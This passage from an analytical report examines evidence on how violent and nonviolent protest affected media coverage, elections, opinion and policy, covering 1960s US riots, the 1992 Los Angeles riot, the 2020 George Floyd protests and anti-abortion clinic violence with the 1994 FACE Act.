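To see whether this pattern was general, Wasow drew a random sample of 500 black-led protests and collected 3,213 newspaper articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in coverage of nonviolent protests as in coverage of protests where participants used violence, while "shot" was about three times as common in coverage of the violent ones. Among articles that mentioned a store, about 46% of those about nonviolent protests described it as the target of a boycott, sit-in or lunch-counter protest, while about 77% of those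 about violent protests also mentioned a riot.

Wasow then compared protests where only the police used violence with protests where only the protesters did. The coverage still used the language of rights when police attacked nonviolent protesters, but it used the language of riots when protesters attacked restrained police. So repression, though it injured activists, could backfire on the authorities. Violence by protesters led to more and longer articles in *The New York Times*, closer to the front page, even after Wasow adjusted for police violence. But this extra coverage was mostly about disorder.

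Wasow also tested whether changes in protest came before changes in news, politics and opinion. Nonviolent protests helped to predict front-page headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next day, and later public concern about the issue. Riots helped to predict headlines and speeches about riots, but did not significantly predict public concern about "social control", a category that combined crime and disorder. The polls for that test were irregular and Wasow converted them to monthly figures, so he could have missed a rapid reaction. Still, the evidence is weakest for the claim that riots changed white opinion.

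### Protests and presidential votes

Wasow compared how counties voted in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. He counted a county as exposed to protest if, in the two years before the election, there was a protest within 100 miles with at least ten participants (or, in one of his data sources, ten arrests). He concentrated on counties that were at least 90% white, where the total vote is a reasonable guide to how white people voted.

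| Protest nearby | Estimated change in Democratic vote share |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent | About +1.6 points |
| Violent | −2.2 to −5.4 points, depending on the model |

The models compare each county with itself over time. This controls for permanent differences between counties, such as a long tradition of voting Republican, but not for everything that changed between elections. Suburbs near cities with riots might have been moving away from the Democrats anyway, for example because of disputes over schools and housing. Wasow tried to reduce this problem by matching exposed counties with similar unexposed ones, but he could match them only on characteristics he had measured.

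Votes for the Democrats are also an indirect measure of a flank effect. They can show whether riots hurt the party that moderate civil rights leaders relied on, but not whether the riots made people think worse of the NAACP.

### Rain in April 1968

There were 137 violent protests across the country after King's assassination on April 4, 1968. Wasow treated the rain that week as a natural experiment because it may have prevented riots in some places.

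Wasow first used rainfall at weather stations within 50 miles of each county's centre to predict whether the county was near a riot. He then tested whether the Democratic vote fell more that November in counties with higher predicted exposure, adjusting for the 1964 vote and for features such as income, education and unemployment.

An invented example shows how rainfall can be used to estimate the effect of riots on voting. Suppose 60% of dry counties were near a riot, compared with 40% of rainy ones, and the Democratic vote share fell by 1.2 points more in the dry counties. Dry weather raised exposure by 20 percentage points, so the implied effect of being near a riot is a drop of 1.2 ÷ 0.2, or 6 points.

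Using rainfall in the week after the assassination, Wasow estimated that riots reduced the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 points in one model and 7.9 in another. Both estimates are imprecise. The first is significant at the 5% level, so its 95% interval must lie between no loss and a loss of 11.2 points. The second is significant at the 1% level, so its 95% interval must lie between losses of 1.9 and 13.9 points.

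The method assumes that rain in that week affected the November vote only by preventing riots, which statisticians call the exclusion restriction. If rain also affected votes in some other way, the calculation would count that influence as an effect of riots and magnify it. In the invented example, if something other than riots caused 0.4 points of the 1.2-point difference, the true effect of a riot would be 4 points rather than 6.

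Wasow checked the assumption using rainfall on days with few riots. Neither rainfall in early April, before the assassination, nor rainfall from April 11 to 30 was significantly related to the vote. This makes it less likely that rainy places simply had different politics.

These checks do not rule out other effects of the weather in the crucial week. Rain may have kept people away from peaceful memorial marches as well as riots, and Wasow's sources recorded few nonviolent protests that month. Rain may also have made some riots smaller without preventing them. His measure covers only whether a riot happened nearby, so any political effect of smaller riots would appear as an effect of fewer riots.

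Critics have raised similar doubts about using weather as an instrument in general. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon examined 289 studies and identified 194 potential violations of the exclusion restriction. Researchers have used weather as an instrument for many different causes, and each of those causes is a possible rival explanation in the other studies. Mellon treats this as strong initial evidence against every such study, though a potential violation may be too small to matter in a particular case.

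*When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, raises another problem while discussing an earlier study of rain and rallies. Neighbouring counties tend to get the same weather, so thousands of counties may provide only as much information as five or ten independent observations. In April 1968, a single band of rain over one region could have coincided with a political shift there. Checking other days helps, but adds only a few more weather patterns.

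The size of the rainfall estimates is another reason for caution. They are three to five times as large as the loss of 1.6 to 1.8 points that Wasow's ordinary regressions found for April 1968. Rain may have determined whether riots occurred mainly in places where they had unusually strong effects. The rainfall method could also be exaggerating the loss, as often happens when an instrument only weakly predicts the variable it is supposed to affect. The smaller estimates seem safer, but they lack the protection against selection effects that using rainfall was meant to provide.

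### Whether the riots elected Nixon

Richard Nixon, the Republican candidate, beat the Democrat Hubert Humphrey by about half a million votes in a three-way race with George Wallace, a segregationist. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, and Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio, which gave him 275 electoral votes. He needed 270, so he would have fallen short if he had lost any of the five except Delaware.

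The simulation uses a riot effect of about 1.96 points, much closer to the estimates from the ordinary regressions than to those based on rainfall. It also assumes that every vote Humphrey regained would have come from Nixon. If Humphrey regained two points in a county, the gap between him and Nixon would narrow by four points if those voters had backed Nixon, but by only two if they had backed Wallace. Wasow argues that the five states were outside Wallace's strongholds in the Deep South, which makes the assumption more reasonable but not certain.

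The simulation's range of uncertainty is also too narrow. Wasow estimated that Humphrey would have gained 763,040 votes nationally, with a 95% interval of about 5% on either side. But the riot effect he used had a standard deviation of 0.25 points, which implies a range of about 25% on either side. He probably drew a separate error for each county, so most of the errors cancelled out. If he had overestimated the effect of riots everywhere, the errors would all have been in the same direction and would not have cancelled out. The riots could plausibly have changed the result of a close election, but 75% is too precise a probability.

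Current Affairs (2020), in a dispute with Wasow, questioned how researchers choose and frame such questions. Researchers could present the same regression as a study of why white voters punished black Americans for riots that followed the murder of a black leader. This framing would change who seems to be at fault, but not the number of votes lost, which is what a campaigner choosing tactics would want to know.

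It is less clear how far the result applies outside the 1960s. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the political scientist Ryan Enos points out that those riots were far more destructive than recent unrest and took place near the peak of racial tension in twentieth-century America. Wasow notes that his data cover a period with more than 750 violent black-led protests, and that if there had been only a few, they might have had a different effect or none.

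### What the riots won

The Fair Housing Act, which banned racial discrimination in most housing, is the best-known concession associated with the April riots. Johnson signed it on April 11, 1968, a week after King's death. But the Senate had passed the bill on March 11, before the riots, so they could have influenced only the final vote in the House of Representatives. Grief over King could also have influenced that vote. The same law made it a federal crime to cross state lines to incite a riot. In June Congress passed the Safe Streets Act, which gave federal money to local police. The political scientist Vesla Weaver found that even liberal Democrats had felt obliged to vote for it because of public anxiety about crime and riots.

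Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in 1971 that governments use benefits to quell unrest. Later research partly supports this. Richard Fording found in 1997 that black political violence led to higher welfare spending, but only under certain conditions, and his 2001 study linked unrest to both social spending and coercive control. John Skrentny argued that the sense of crisis after riots led white politicians and business leaders to accept affirmative action. Other researchers found no effect on spending or disputed the methods of the studies that found one.

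*How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty Spending* (2020), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports a larger difference. Three social scientists found that counties with civil rights activity received almost 50% more money from Johnson's anti-poverty programme than counties without it. The article presents this as proof that protest works. But the study measured civil rights activity in general rather than riots, and counties with an active movement probably also had more organisations able to apply for grants.

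Riots could increase federal spending and still lose elections for the party that approved it, because officials and voters made these decisions separately. Suppose a riot persuades federal officials to send a city $10 million, but 2% of the three million voters within 100 miles abandon the party that sent it. The party would lose 60,000 votes even though the city got its money. Officials may also grant the money within weeks, while voters can't respond at the polls until November.

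The form of a concession partly determines whether it survives an election. Nixon left the Fair Housing Act in place, and Congress strengthened its enforcement in 1988. But in 1973 Nixon began to dismantle the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that had led the War on Poverty.

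## Los Angeles in 1992 and the racial justice protests of 2020

Wasow estimates that the riots of April 1968 lost the Democrats votes and perhaps the presidency. Two later episodes turned out differently. In June 1992, about a month after a riot in Los Angeles, voters who lived near it had become more willing to pay for public schools. Americans came to think worse of the police and to see more discrimination against Black people, at least for a while, during the 2020 protests over the police murder of George Floyd, some of which were destructive.

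### School bonds after the Los Angeles riot

On April 29, 1992, a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. Rioting began within hours around Florence and Normandie Avenues in South Central Los Angeles, and 54 people died. California had already scheduled a primary election for June 2, when voters would decide whether the state should borrow money for public schools and, separately, for universities. They had voted on two similar measures in June 1990.

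In 2019 the political scientists Enos, Kaufman and Sands compared the two elections by subtracting the change in support for the university bonds from the change in support for the school bonds. Most pupils in the city's public schools were not white, and people blamed the riot partly on poor schooling. University funding had much less to do with the riot, so the subtraction should remove any general change in willingness to spend on education. In an online appendix, they defended the assumption that the measures and the contests were similar enough to compare.

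| Voters | Shift towards school bonds, relative to university bonds |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles basin, within about 30 km of the riot's centre | +4.9 points |
| White voters in the basin | +2.8 points |
| Black voters in the basin | +7.3 points |
| Los Angeles County | +0.3 points |
| California | −0.4 points |

Ballots are secret, so the figures for Black and white voters are estimates based on the racial make-up of each precinct. The 95% interval for the whole basin runs from 3.7 to 6.1 points.

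Enos and colleagues treat the small figures for the county and the state as evidence that the effect was local. But the county includes the basin. If the basin supplied half of the county's votes, the other half must have shifted about 4 points against the school bonds to bring the total down to 0.3. That would be a backlash in the outer suburbs, unless the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

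Within the basin, the shift was larger closer to the riot. Distance from other Black neighbourhoods predicted the shift less well, which suggests that the riot mattered more than television coverage of the King case. The riot's effect is harder to separate from the effect of anger at the verdict, since the people who lived nearest may also have had the most reason to resent the police. Enos and colleagues also had only two elections to compare, so they couldn't check whether support for the two kinds of bond had moved in parallel before 1992.

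### New voters and changed minds

Much of the shift seems to have come from people who would not otherwise have voted. A survey under way when the riot began reached 426 Black residents, some before the riot and some after, and their support for education spending did not change. The white sample was too small and uneven to show whether white residents changed their minds.

In the week after the riot, 24,587 people in the Los Angeles basin registered to vote, compared with 5,579 the week before. The new registrants were more likely to be Black, to live near the riot and to register as Democrats. The Monkey Cage's research summary *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018) concludes that the riot changed support for policy by mobilising both white and Black voters. Some of these people would have registered anyway, but the riot disrupted the last days before the deadline, and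 officials extended it. Even so, the late surge was unusually large compared with other years.

New registrations probably can't explain the whole shift. If a million people in the basin voted, newcomers would be about 2.5% of them. Even if every newcomer had voted for the school bonds and against the university bonds, the gap would have widened by only about 2.5 points. People who were already registered but often skipped primaries may account for some of the rest. Turnout among registered voters in the county rose by 10.6 points between the two elections, compared with an average of 6.0 points in the next five largest counties.

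The mobilisation lasted. In California's 2005 voter file, Enos and colleagues found about half of the people who had registered just before or just after the riot. Those who had registered after it voted in 2004 at the same rate as those who had registered before, and 87% of the Black Democrats and 82% of the white Democrats in the later group had kept their party affiliation. The file doesn't record whether they still favoured spending more on schools.

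### Why the result differs from 1968

Wasow's main estimates are for mostly white counties, so they provide little evidence about Black voters, who shifted most in Los Angeles. White voters in the basin shifted in the same direction, though, so race alone cannot explain why the findings differ.

Distance may be part of the explanation. Many voters in the counties Wasow counted as near a riot would have known about it only from the news. People in the Los Angeles basin were more likely to know the conditions that angered the rioters, and had more reason to fear another riot if nothing changed.

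The question on the ballot was also different. A voter could support the school bonds without approving of the riot. In a national survey taken during the riot, only 17% of white respondents said anger over the verdict justified the violence, but in later surveys 65% of Americans said the violence had made addressing poverty more urgent. In a presidential election, a voter has to choose a candidate with positions on policing as well as poverty. *How Urban Riots Influence Political Behavior*, a study of the 2011 London riots, points out that people can change their views on an issue without changing whom they vote for.

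Enos and colleagues suggest that a single riot might evoke sympathy while a long series of riots provokes backlash, which is plausible but hard to test with one city. They also suspect that some earlier findings of backlash are spurious, because riots tend to break out where opinion or policy is already turning against the rioters' group. That criticism applies less to Wasow's rainfall estimates than to simple comparisons between cities.

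The two results are compatible, because a riot could mobilise enough voters in one city to swing a local vote on schools while alienating enough voters elsewhere to swing a national election the other way.

### Opinion after George Floyd's murder

Derek Chauvin, a Minneapolis police officer, murdered Floyd on May 25, 2020. By the first week of June, people had protested in more than 140 American cities, according to *The George Floyd Effect*, a study of how police behaviour changed afterwards. Chenoweth and Jeremy Pressman examined about 7,300 events from that summer and found no property damage or injuries to police at about 96% of them, which leaves well over 200 events where one or both occurred.

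Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, used a survey of about 900 Americans a day. They compared answers from just before and just after May 28, by which time the protests had spread across the country. Unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale (27% of a standard deviation), and perceived discrimination against Black people rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale (16% of a standard deviation). These are large shifts for attitudes that usually change slowly.

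Opinion shifted mostly among people who were already sympathetic: strong Democrats and people low in racial prejudice. Conservatives and people high in prejudice hardly changed their views in either direction, so the protests widened the political divide without a large backlash. White respondents' views had drifted back towards their earlier level by September 2020, when the data end, while the shifts among Black, Latino and Asian respondents were more durable.

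Support for the Black Lives Matter movement followed a similar course, falling from two-thirds of American adults in June 2020 to about half in 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. The timing may have made the initial reaction unusually strong. Brookings' *Lessons learned from the post-George Floyd protests* notes that most of the country had just spent more than two months under stay-at-home orders.

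### Budgets, laws and the violent minority

Changes to the law lasted longer than cuts to police budgets. Several cities restricted chokeholds. Colorado made it easier to sue officers in state courts, and New York repealed a law that had kept police disciplinary records secret. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a police reform bill named after Floyd, but the Senate never passed it.

Austin, Texas, voted in August 2020 to cut or redirect about a third of its police budget, then restored the money a year later after the state passed a law penalising such cuts. In Minneapolis, most of the city council had promised to dismantle the police department, but in 2021 voters rejected a proposal to replace it. "Defund the police" had always been less popular than the protests. Researchers cited by Manekin and Mitts found that most people supported protests described as opposing police brutality,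 but not protests described as seeking to defund the police.

It is very hard to tell how much the violent events contributed to any of this. Protesters burned down a Minneapolis police station on the night of May 28, the date Reny and Newman used as their dividing line. A jump in opinion at that point could reflect the fire, the marches or the video of Floyd's death. Reny and Newman found little change in opinion around 15 other police killings that did not lead to national protests. This suggests that protest mattered, but those killings also received far less news coverage, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of violent and peaceful protest.

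Comparing counties doesn't settle the question either. Reny and Newman found almost the same shift in counties with no protests as in counties with several, probably because people were reacting to national news. Other research, cited in McLaren and Walker's study of protest tactics, found more support for the movement's policy goals in counties with both violent and peaceful protests. But those counties probably differ from quieter ones in many other ways.

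The violence evidently didn't prevent a large shift towards the protesters' position. The shift might have been larger or lasted longer if every event had been peaceful. But if the fires and looting helped keep the protests in the news, opinion might have moved less without them.

### How Black and white Americans judge tactics

An experiment can separate the tactics, though only in hypothetical events. In December 2022, McLaren and Walker (2024), in *By Any Means Necessary?*, showed 1,563 Black and 1,435 white Americans one of five invented news articles. Four described the police killing of an unarmed Black man in St. Louis and a march in response. One of these described only the march. In the other three, participants also blocked a motorway exit, looted the shop where the shooting had taken place, or set fire to the police headquarters. Nobody was hurt in any version. The fifth article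 was about climate change and mentioned no protest.

Both groups judged blocking the exit to be as justified and reasonable as marching. Both approved much less of looting and burning, and white respondents were more likely than Black respondents to call these actions unreasonable. Respondents generally reacted worse to looting than to burning the police headquarters, possibly because the police were a more obvious target for this protest than the shopkeeper.

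White respondents low in racial resentment judged looting and burning much more harshly than marching. Those high in resentment disapproved of marching too, and saw little difference between it and burning down a police building. Violence therefore reduced approval of the protesters mainly among people who would otherwise have sympathised with them.

McLaren and Walker also asked whether Black Lives Matter would be effective at advancing racial equality. White respondents who read about any of the four protests were more likely to say yes than those who read about climate change. The article about the fire produced the largest increase, 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Black respondents' answers did not change. These results are weak evidence that arson wins support, because people who oppose a movement can still expect it to succeed.

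### The same march, judged differently

McLaren and Walker chose photographs that hid the protesters' race, whereas Manekin and Mitts (2022), in *Effective for Whom?*, varied it. In 2018 and 2019 they showed Americans an article about protesters who marched, blocked traffic or destroyed police cars, with names and a photograph suggesting that the protesters were either Black or white. Readers rated the protest from 0 (completely nonviolent) to 10 (extremely violent). A parallel experiment in Israel compared Jewish protesters from the white majority with Arab and Ethiopian Israelis.

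On average, Americans rated Black protesters 0.24 points more violent than white protesters who had done the same thing. In Israel the gap was 0.43 points for Ethiopian protesters and 0.62 for Arab protesters. The bias was clearest for peaceful marches. When protesters destroyed property, Black and Arab protesters were rated about as violent as majority-group protesters, and Ethiopian protesters slightly less violent.

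Whether a protest counts as violent therefore depends partly on the audience's judgment, which varies with who is protesting. But what the protesters did mattered far more. Destroying police cars raised Americans' ratings of how violent a protest was by 3.4 points, about 14 times the effect of race.

The experiments also provide tentative evidence that real riots can change how people see an unrelated peaceful march. In the first American experiment, about 5% of those who read about white marchers later recalled violence that the article had not mentioned. In a second experiment, which Manekin and Mitts ran in June 2020 during the Floyd protests, about 31% did so after reading about white people marching against layoffs. In Israel, which had no comparable unrest that month, the figure did not rise. This pattern is consistent with guilt by association, but the comparison is only suggestive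 because the articles and samples differed between the two experiments.

Dollbaum, Borbáth and Dollbaum (2023), in *A Comment on Manekin & Mitts 2022*, reanalysed the data behind these results. They confirmed the general direction of the effects but found the American evidence fragile. When they weighted the samples to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and education, only three of the six American results were statistically significant, down from five. The Israeli results were more robust, with ten of twelve still significant.

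Using NAVCO data on campaigns between 1946 and 2006, Manekin and Mitts made the broader claim that nonviolence improved the chances of success for dominant ethnic groups but not for minorities. Dollbaum and colleagues found that almost 80% of the observations were duplicates, which gave some campaigns far more weight than others. After they corrected for this, the difference between dominant groups and minorities was no longer statistically significant, and by one measure of group status it disappeared.

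In the second experiment, some readers were also told that the protesters had publicly committed to nonviolence. This made white American protesters seem less violent. For Black protesters, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Moderates often make such statements to separate themselves from a radical flank, but the statements may help less for the groups that audiences most readily see as violent.

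## Violence against abortion clinics in the United States

Some opponents of abortion in the United States planned arsons, bombings and murders over several decades, unlike most rioters, whose violence is brief and unplanned. The wider movement wanted to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and the Court did so in June 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The violence probably contributed little to that victory. Attacks reduced abortions locally, but most patients went elsewhere, and the killings helped bring about a federal law that made even peaceful blockades much riskier for participants.

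For most of this period, doctors performed more than a million abortions a year, and many people in the anti-abortion movement believed that each one killed a child. Very few of them concluded that they should kill anyone, even though they thought, like some people who fear an AI catastrophe, that they were trying to stop mass death.

### From arson to murder

The attacks began in March 1976 with an arson at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Eugene, Oregon, according to *Aftershocks* (Jacobson and Royer, 2010), an economic study of clinic violence. Thirteen more followed in the late 1970s, mostly carried out by people acting alone. Organised groups appeared in the 1980s. The Pro-Life Action League, founded by Joe Scheidler in Chicago, promoted sit-ins and other disruption, while the Army of God, an informal network, openly advocated violence.

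Many scholars trace the extremist groups to frustration over the failure to overturn *Roe*. Jacobson and Royer also found that first attacks were more likely when regional support for abortion services was greater. Both findings suggest that activists turned to violence when they were losing. If so, this selection effect would make violence look less effective than it is in a simple comparison of violent and nonviolent movements.

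Operation Rescue, led by Randall Terry, organized mass blockades in which members sat in front of clinic doors until police carried them away. Georgia State University Library's *Clinic Violence Timeline* dates the group's founding to 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *1,000 Arrested in Blockades of Abortion Clinics* (1988) reported that police arrested more than 1,000 people in at least 27 cities on one Saturday in October 1988. In 1991 the group blockaded three clinics in Wichita, Kansas, for six weeks. It never formally endorsed violence, although its slogan was "If you think abortion is murder, act like it."

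In March 1993 Michael Griffin shot and killed David Gunn, a doctor, outside a clinic in Pensacola, Florida. That August Shelley Shannon shot and wounded George Tiller, a doctor in Wichita. In July 1994 Paul Hill, who had publicly defended Gunn's murder, killed another Pensacola doctor and the man escorting him. In December John Salvi killed two receptionists at clinics in Brookline, Massachusetts. A bomb in Alabama and a sniper in New York State killed two more people in 1998. In May 2009 a different attacker shot and killed Tiller. In November 2015 a man shot and killed three people and wounded nine at a Planned Parenthood clinic in Colorado Springs, according to Feminist Campus' *What You Need to Know*.

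The table below combines counts from the National Abortion Federation's *2017 Violence and Disruption Statistics* with later totals from its *NAF 2024 Violence & Disruption Report*. The last column is the difference between the two.

| Incidents | 1977–89 | 1990–99 | 2000–09 | 2010–17 | 2018–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murders | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Attempted murders | 0 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Bombings | 25 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
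| Arsons | 64 | 96 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Blockades | 385 | 289 | 87 | 238 | 72 |
| Arrests at blockades | 24,380 | 9,447 | 4 | 16 | 67 |

The federation is the professional association of abortion providers and campaigns for strict enforcement of the federal law that protects clinics, so it has an interest in showing that clinics are in danger. Its figures for murder and arson are fairly reliable even so, because these crimes are hard to hide or invent, and it records a fire as arson only if the authorities do. Its figures for threats and harassment depend much more on how many clinics send in reports. Its counts include some incidents outside the United States, and some of its yearly totals for the 1990s are wrong. The total for violence in 1999, for example, is 3, although the same column lists 193 cases of trespassing.

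### What the attacks did to abortion services

The attackers wanted to stop abortions, so their success is easier to measure than that of most political violence. Jacobson and Royer took the dates of arsons, bombings and shootings mainly from the federal agency that investigates them, and added the federation's records of attacks with butyric acid, a foul-smelling chemical. They combined these data with monthly counts of births and a census of abortion providers for selected years from 1974 to 2000.

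Attacked counties had almost four times the abortion rate of other counties with providers, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Jacobson and Royer used difference-in-differences, comparing the changes in 140 counties after their first attack with the changes in other counties. This works only if the timing of the attacks was more or less random. If an attack followed a surge of local hostility to abortion, for example, the estimated effect of the attack would include the effects of the hostility. Jacobson and Royer found no increase in local newspaper coverage of abortion before the attacks, which is some evidence against such surges.

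After an attack, the county's abortion rate fell by about 8%, or 3.2 abortions a year for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. The number of providers per woman also fell by about 8%, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The losses were among clinics and doctors' offices rather than hospitals, and they lasted for years. The largest clinics mostly survived, but the number of medium-sized ones, which performed between 400 and 999 abortions a year, fell by about a third, perhaps because they had less money for repairs and guards.

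Most patients found another provider. For every 100 fewer abortions that clinics and doctors' offices performed in an attacked county, those in counties within 50 miles performed about 65 more. The estimate is imprecise, and the true number could be 100.

Birth records provide a separate check, because a woman who has an abortion doesn't appear in them, however far she travels. Between 7 and 11 months after an attack, births to women living in the county rose by about 1%, then returned to normal. Attacked counties had averaged 852 births a month, so a 1% rise for five months in 140 counties comes to about 6,000 births. Jacobson and Royer estimate that the same counties had between 45,650 and 69,760 fewer abortions in the year after an attack. The extra births account for only about a tenth of that decline. Some of the other women may have travelled more than 50 miles for an abortion, and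 some abortions may have gone unreported.

The attacks had a larger effect on women with few alternatives. Births rose by 1.3% to 1.4% in attacked counties with few or a moderate number of providers for their population, but did not rise in those with the most. The increase was temporary. In the published version of the study, Jacobson and Royer (2011) describe the overall effect as "much smaller" than the local one once they account for travel.

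The method removes any change that affected the whole country at once, so it would miss a doctor in Ohio who stopped performing abortions because of Gunn's murder. This is a serious limitation because the national number of providers relative to population had fallen more than 40% from its peak by the early 2000s, and the local effects can explain little of that decline. Attacked counties contained roughly half of the women who lived in counties with providers, so an 8% loss there would lower the national figure by about 4%, even if none of the lost providers had been replaced nearby. The other 36 points could reflect the loss of doctors frightened by distant attacks, but also of many who stopped for unrelated reasons.

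### Whether doctors and staff were frightened away

Stanley Henshaw and Lawrence Finer, who studied abortion providers, suspected that violence, particularly the murder of doctors, was a main cause of the national decline. The murders did have much larger local effects than the fires. Jacobson and Royer estimate that a murder or attempted murder reduced the number of providers outside hospitals by more than 75%. The attackers had targeted large providers, but many of those that disappeared were small, so fear is a more likely explanation than physical damage. But only three of the first attacks in their data were murders or attempted murders, and Jacobson and Royer warn against inferring much from so few.

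Clinics also lost staff. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *1996 Clinic Violence Survey Report* found that 9% of clinics had resignations because of anti-abortion violence in 1995, and 3.8% in 1996. Jacobson and Royer cite 23% for 2005, a year with little violence, but that figure includes resignations over harassment and intimidation, which may explain part of the difference. None of these figures separates doctors from other staff, so they are only indirect evidence about doctors' willingness to perform abortions.

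A 2007 study by the political scientist Alesha Doan compared places with different amounts of protest. According to Jacobson and Royer's summary, picketing and bomb threats were associated with fewer providers, but protest was only weakly related to the abortion rate, which fits the evidence on travel. Patients seem to have been harder to deter than staff. In an earlier study of 300 women whom protesters had approached outside a clinic in Buffalo, New York, many were upset but none changed her decision.

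After Tiller's murder in 2009, his family closed his clinic permanently. None of the earlier murders had closed a clinic for good, perhaps because the other clinics employed several doctors. Another organisation, Trust Women, now runs a clinic in Wichita.

### The law of 1994

Congress was already considering a law against blockades when Griffin killed Gunn. Mel Levine, a congressman from the Los Angeles area, introduced a bill in 1991. It gained supporters the following spring, when Operation Rescue brought several hundred protesters to Buffalo, according to the encyclopedia entry *Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (1994)*. The shootings of 1993 made the bill more urgent, and President Clinton signed it in May 1994.

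The Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act (FACE Act) made it a federal crime to use force, threats or physical obstruction to stop people from providing or obtaining reproductive health care. Peaceful picketing remained legal. A first offence of peaceful obstruction carries up to six months in prison and a $10,000 fine, and an offence that causes a death can carry a life sentence, according to *Abortion Clinics* (1998), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO. In one early case, six people received sentences of up to six months for blockading a clinic in Milwaukee, according to the Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Violence Against Health Care Providers*.

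Murder and arson were already crimes, so the Freedom of Access to Clinic Entrances Act changed the most for protesters who blocked clinic doorways. These blockaders therefore bore much of the legal backlash to the killings. They were themselves a radical flank relative to the movement's lobbyists and lawyers, who lost very little from a law against obstruction.

Two Supreme Court rulings in the same year weakened the blockaders' position. The Court allowed the use of federal racketeering law against blockade leaders even if they had no financial motive, and it allowed judges to keep protesters away from clinic entrances. The Christian Science Monitor's *Abortion Foes Plot Low-Key Strategy After Court Rulings* predicted that the changes would also deter people who merely handed out pamphlets. Some of the legal defeats were temporary. The racketeering case against Scheidler, which began in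 1986, ended in his favour twenty years later, and in 2014 the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from clinic entrances.

The National Abortion Federation's yearly figures show that mass blockades were shrinking before the act became law. But Terry says in LifeSiteNews' *URGENT MESSAGE to TRUMP from pro-lifers* (2026) that the act broke the back of the movement. Mary Ziegler, a historian of the abortion debate, likewise told Mother Jones in *Inside the latest, and scariest, iteration of America's endless abortion wars* (2026) that there was a "big, foundational shift" once protesters risked real prison time.

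| Year | Blockades | Arrests | Arrests per blockade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 34 | 1,363 | 40 |
| 1991 | 41 | 3,885 | 95 |
| 1992 | 83 | 2,580 | 31 |
| 1993 | 66 | 1,236 | 19 |
| 1994 | 25 | 217 | 9 |
| 1995 | 5 | 54 | 11 |

Arrests fell by 68% between 1991 and 1993. Arrests are a rough measure of recruitment, since one person could be arrested many times and some police forces were stricter than others. Still, a decline this large suggests that Operation Rescue was losing participants before they faced federal prison. Local injunctions and fines may have discouraged some, and Gunn's murder may have driven others away during 1993. The act probably sped up a collapse that had already begun.

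GAO's survey also suggests that the act worked, but it exaggerates the effect. Of 42 clinics, 27 reported blockades in the two years before the act and only 6 in the two years before the survey. The number reporting death threats fell from 31 to 16, and 35 clinics credited the act with deterring or reducing incidents. However, abortion-rights groups had chosen these clinics because they had suffered unusually badly before 1994, and incidents at such clinics tend to fall whatever the government does. In a broader survey by the Feminist Majority Foundation, the share of clinics reporting severe violence also fell, from 51.9% in 1994 to 22.2% in 1998.

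One anti-abortion organisation told GAO that the act had caused more extreme violence by driving peaceful protesters away. All four murders of 1994 took place after Clinton signed it, but the claim fits the longer record poorly. The killings had started in 1993, and the federation's count of arsons fell from an average of about 12 a year between 1990 and 1993 to about 7 a year between 1995 and 1999.

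Blockades became common again while the act was still in force, rising from 1 in 2010 to 104 in 2017, though they were much smaller than the earlier ones. Police made only 10 arrests at blockades in 2017, so the act may have become a weaker deterrent because the authorities seldom enforced it.

### Pardons and the return of the blockades

President Biden's Justice Department began to use the act more often in 2022, after *Dobbs*. In January 2025 President Trump pardoned 23 people convicted under it. Lauren Handy, who took part in a blockade in Washington, had received the longest sentence among them, 57 months. According to The Dialog's *Justice Department report alleges Biden administration bias in prosecutions of pro-life activists*, Trump's Justice Department then said it would enforce the law only in "extraordinary circumstances", such as death, serious injury or serious damage to property,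 and dropped three civil lawsuits. Mother Jones reports that federal investigators also handed over a case about a hoax bomb threat to a clinic in Charlotte, North Carolina, to the authorities in the suspect's home state.

Some of the pardoned activists soon went back to clinics. In July 2025 two of them joined an invasion of a clinic in Upland, Pennsylvania, according to the National Abortion Federation's *NAF 2025 Violence & Disruption Report*. Terry helped found a new group, Rescue Resurrection, which blockaded a Planned Parenthood clinic in Memphis that December. Police arrested 17 people. The anti-abortion outlet LifeSiteNews reported in *Disorderly conduct charge dismissed against pro-lifers in Memphis rescue* that they faced only state charges of trespass and disorderly conduct.

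The federation counted 6 blockades in 2025, up from 1 in 2024, and 4 arsons, up from none. Death threats and other threats of harm rose from 38 to 81. The federation attributes the blockades to weaker enforcement, which is plausible given who took part. The other increases are harder to interpret. More clinics answered the survey for 2025 than the one for 2024, according to *Death Threats Against Abortion Providers Doubled Last Year* (2026), an article in a newsletter that supports abortion rights. Threats were also unusually low in 2024. The federation's total of 296 for 2023 and 2024 implies about 258 in 2023 alone, more than three times the 2025 figure.

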